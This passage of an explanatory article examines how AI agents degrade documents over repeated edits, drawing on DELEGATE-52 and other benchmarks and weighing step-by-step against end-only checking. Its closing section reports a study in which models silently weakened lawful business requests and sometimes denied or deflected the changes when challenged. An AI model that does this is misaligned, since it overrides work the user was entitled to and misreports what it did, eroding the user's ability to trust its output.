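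The researchers also found that the damage is uneven. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points account for about 80 percent of it. Models typically return a document nearly intact several times and then ruin a large part of it in a single round trip. A score of 80.9 therefore reflects many documents that are almost perfect and a few that are unusable, rather than every document being a fifth wrong.

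This makes a short trial misleading in two ways. An employer who measures the average loss on one round trip and multiplies it by the number of trips will overestimate the damage. But one who tries a single round trip and sees no problem will probably miss the serious failures, which affected 6.5 percent of Gemini's runs by the end of the first round trip and 38 percent by the end of the tenth.

The loss slows but doesn't stop. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions by repeating the same edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7.

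#### What makes it worse

Models damage longer documents more. In documents of about 750 words, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4 percent of the content after 20 interactions, but in documents ten times as long it kept only 59.9 percent. The irrelevant files also lowered its score, which rose from 71.5 to 77.8 at the normal length without them. People who give an agent a whole shared folder as a precaution may make its work less reliable.

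The type of error changes as models improve. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but got it wrong. A wrong date in a complete-looking table is harder to notice than a missing section.

### How far the test applies to office writing

DELEGATE-52 provides little evidence about changing the tone of an email. The researchers needed edits that can be reversed, such as sorting, splitting, merging and converting, and "Make this friendlier" has no exact opposite. Models did worse at restructuring whole documents than at making local changes to the wording. However, they also did worse on ordinary prose and recipes than on computer code. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026, reports a loss of less than 1 percent in Python programs.

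The test can also be harsher than real work. A manager who has an agent split a ledger usually doesn't ask it to put the ledger back together, so each request gives it one chance to make a mistake, while a round trip gives it two. The scores measure how much of the document survives the round trip, not whether the model did the first edit well.

The Microsoft note replies to discussion of the paper and is the closest thing to a rebuttal, although the same team wrote both. In it, the researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test with little human intervention, and argue that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their own work, dividing it up and using software made for the task. They give no figures for how much these measures help. For the paper, they had tested one simple version by letting four GPT models run programs and edit files directly. All four did slightly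 worse with these tools. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with them and 71.5 without. The researchers don't regard their basic set-up as representative of products built for a particular job.

#### Newer models

The published DELEGATE-52 scores cover no models released after early 2026, which is a serious limit because models improve quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from late 2024, scored 14.7 after 20 interactions, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5.

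Other tests suggest that the improvement has continued, though perhaps not smoothly. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) tests whether agents can extract from clinical trial plans the table that shows which procedure happens at which visit. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in DELEGATE-52, scored 54.7 percent in February, and Claude Opus 5 scored 86.0 percent in July. The best agents released since then have scored between about 84 and 87 percent. These agents reliably find the right passages but still make mistakes in how the pieces fit together, such as the timeline of a study. The test measures reading, so it can't show whether the same models would damage a document by editing it.

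In July, *DocOps* (2026) tested agents on document tasks of increasing difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 72.5 percent of the easiest and 23.7 percent of the hardest, which involve a whole workflow. GPT-5.5 is no longer among OpenAI's best models, so the second figure is probably out of date. The gap between the two is more useful, because it suggests that an agent that does one step well may still fail to finish a long job.

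### Finished projects

Tests of finished work give a more favourable picture. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

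This is a very large rise for thirteen months, and it weakens any argument that relies on agents being unable to complete a commission. But a client doesn't know in advance which 41 percent of projects will succeed, so someone still has to inspect all of them. The index covers freelance work in general, not only documents. Its standard is also demanding, and some of the other 59 percent might be good enough for a client who cares more about the price.

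GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is closer to office work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their real work, such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Other experts then compared the models' versions with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the experts rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the tasks. Newer models have since done much better. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Opus 5 led all other models at its release on a version of GDPval and on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work by agents. These rankings don't measure how often a model's work would satisfy an employer.

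The results on finished projects and on repeated edits can both be true because they measure different things. In a freelance project, a judge rates something new that the agent has made, while DELEGATE-52 tests whether an existing document is still correct after many changes. An agent could write an excellent staff handbook and still damage it during the tenth update, when nobody reads the whole thing any more. Office documents such as price lists, contracts and policies often stay in use for a long time, so for them the second kind of test matters as much as the first.

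### Checking every step or only the end

An employer who hands over a document has to decide when someone will check it. A writer who exchanges 13 messages with a chatbot about a blog post can correct it along the way. Sending Claude Code a single prompt saves that time, but the writer can then find mistakes only in the finished post, and she may miss them.

In Demirer and colleagues' (2026) theory of chained tasks, when a model can do several steps in a row, a firm can let it do them all and have a person check only the last result. This saves the checks in between, but one bad step can spoil the whole result.

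A simple calculation shows when the saving is worth it. Suppose a report takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. Instructing the model and checking one step takes s minutes, and instructing it once and checking the finished report takes e minutes. If the model repeats whatever fails, the expected times are

checking each step: n × s / p

checking only the end: e / pⁿ

The table uses invented values of five steps, six minutes for each step and twelve minutes for the finished report.

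| Chance of getting a step right | Chance that all five are right | Minutes if she checks each step | Minutes if she checks only the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 32 | 16 |
| 80% | 33% | 38 | 37 |
| 70% | 17% | 43 | 71 |

When p is 80 percent, the two methods take about the same time. Below that, checking only the end is slower, because most reports fail and the model has to start again. Above it, small improvements in the model save a lot of time. Raising p from 80 to 95 percent more than halves the time for checking only the end, but cuts the time for checking each step by about a sixth. Firms could therefore gain little from handing over whole documents for years, and then a lot within a few model releases.

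For the same reason, it can make sense to let the model do a step that a person does better. If a worker takes back the third of five steps, she has to check the first two, do the third and write new instructions for the rest. Unless the model is very bad at the third step, this may take more effort than it saves.

The cost of running the model hardly affects the choice, because the person's time costs more. In the benchmark runs described in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 cost an average of $2.03 per task, less than a few minutes of most professionals' time.

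#### Mistakes that the check misses

The calculation assumes that the checker finds every mistake, which is optimistic, especially at the end. After one step, she can look for changes the model wasn't supposed to make, but after five, nearly everything has changed and a wrong figure no longer stands out.

Suppose the model gets 95 percent of steps right, a check after each step catches nine mistakes in ten, and a check at the end catches half. About 3 percent of her reports would still contain a mistake if she checked every step, compared with about 13 percent if she checked only at the end. Checking only at the end would save her 16 minutes per report, which may justify the extra mistakes in an internal newsletter but not in a contract.

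DELEGATE-52 suggests checking after steps that reorganise the whole document, such as merging two files, and letting the model make local changes without a check after each one. She can also keep a copy of the original and compare totals or names against it at the end.

Software can do part of the checking. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RevGuard*, describe a system that turns an instruction into a contract listing what an agent may change in a specific version of a file. The system then saves only the exact changes it has previewed. The researchers planted faults in 144 trials with scientific documents, and none reached the saved files. But RevGuard controls where the agent writes and doesn't test whether the new text is true, so an agent can still introduce errors in a paragraph it is allowed to edit. According to *WordEval* (2026), a test of how agents edit Word files, checks of the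 visible text or a screenshot can also miss failures in the underlying file.

#### Changes the model makes on purpose

Some differences between what a manager asks for and what she receives are not accidental. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 current models on 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated or writing a personnel policy, and measured how often each model weakened or altered the request without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8 percent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 percent. The other 13 models averaged 5.8 percent, though Gemini 4 Neon reached 13.8 percent and GPT-6.2 Sol 12.4 percent. The two Claude models did it most often in legal work, at 70.8 percent.

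When AlShikh challenged Claude on 65 of these changes, in about three quarters of cases it acknowledged substituting its own judgment. In a fifth, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The requests came from a single researcher, and what counts as weakening a clause is partly a matter of opinion. A cautious employer might welcome some of the changes, but she needs to know about them to decide whether to accept them.

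Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest of the *Remote Labor Index* scores above but also the second-highest rate of silent changes in AlShikh's test, so even the best-scoring agent's work needs checking. The check has to cover more than the document's quality, because the finished contract may seem clear, correct and well drafted on its own, and only a comparison with the agreed terms will show that the payment deadline has a new exception.
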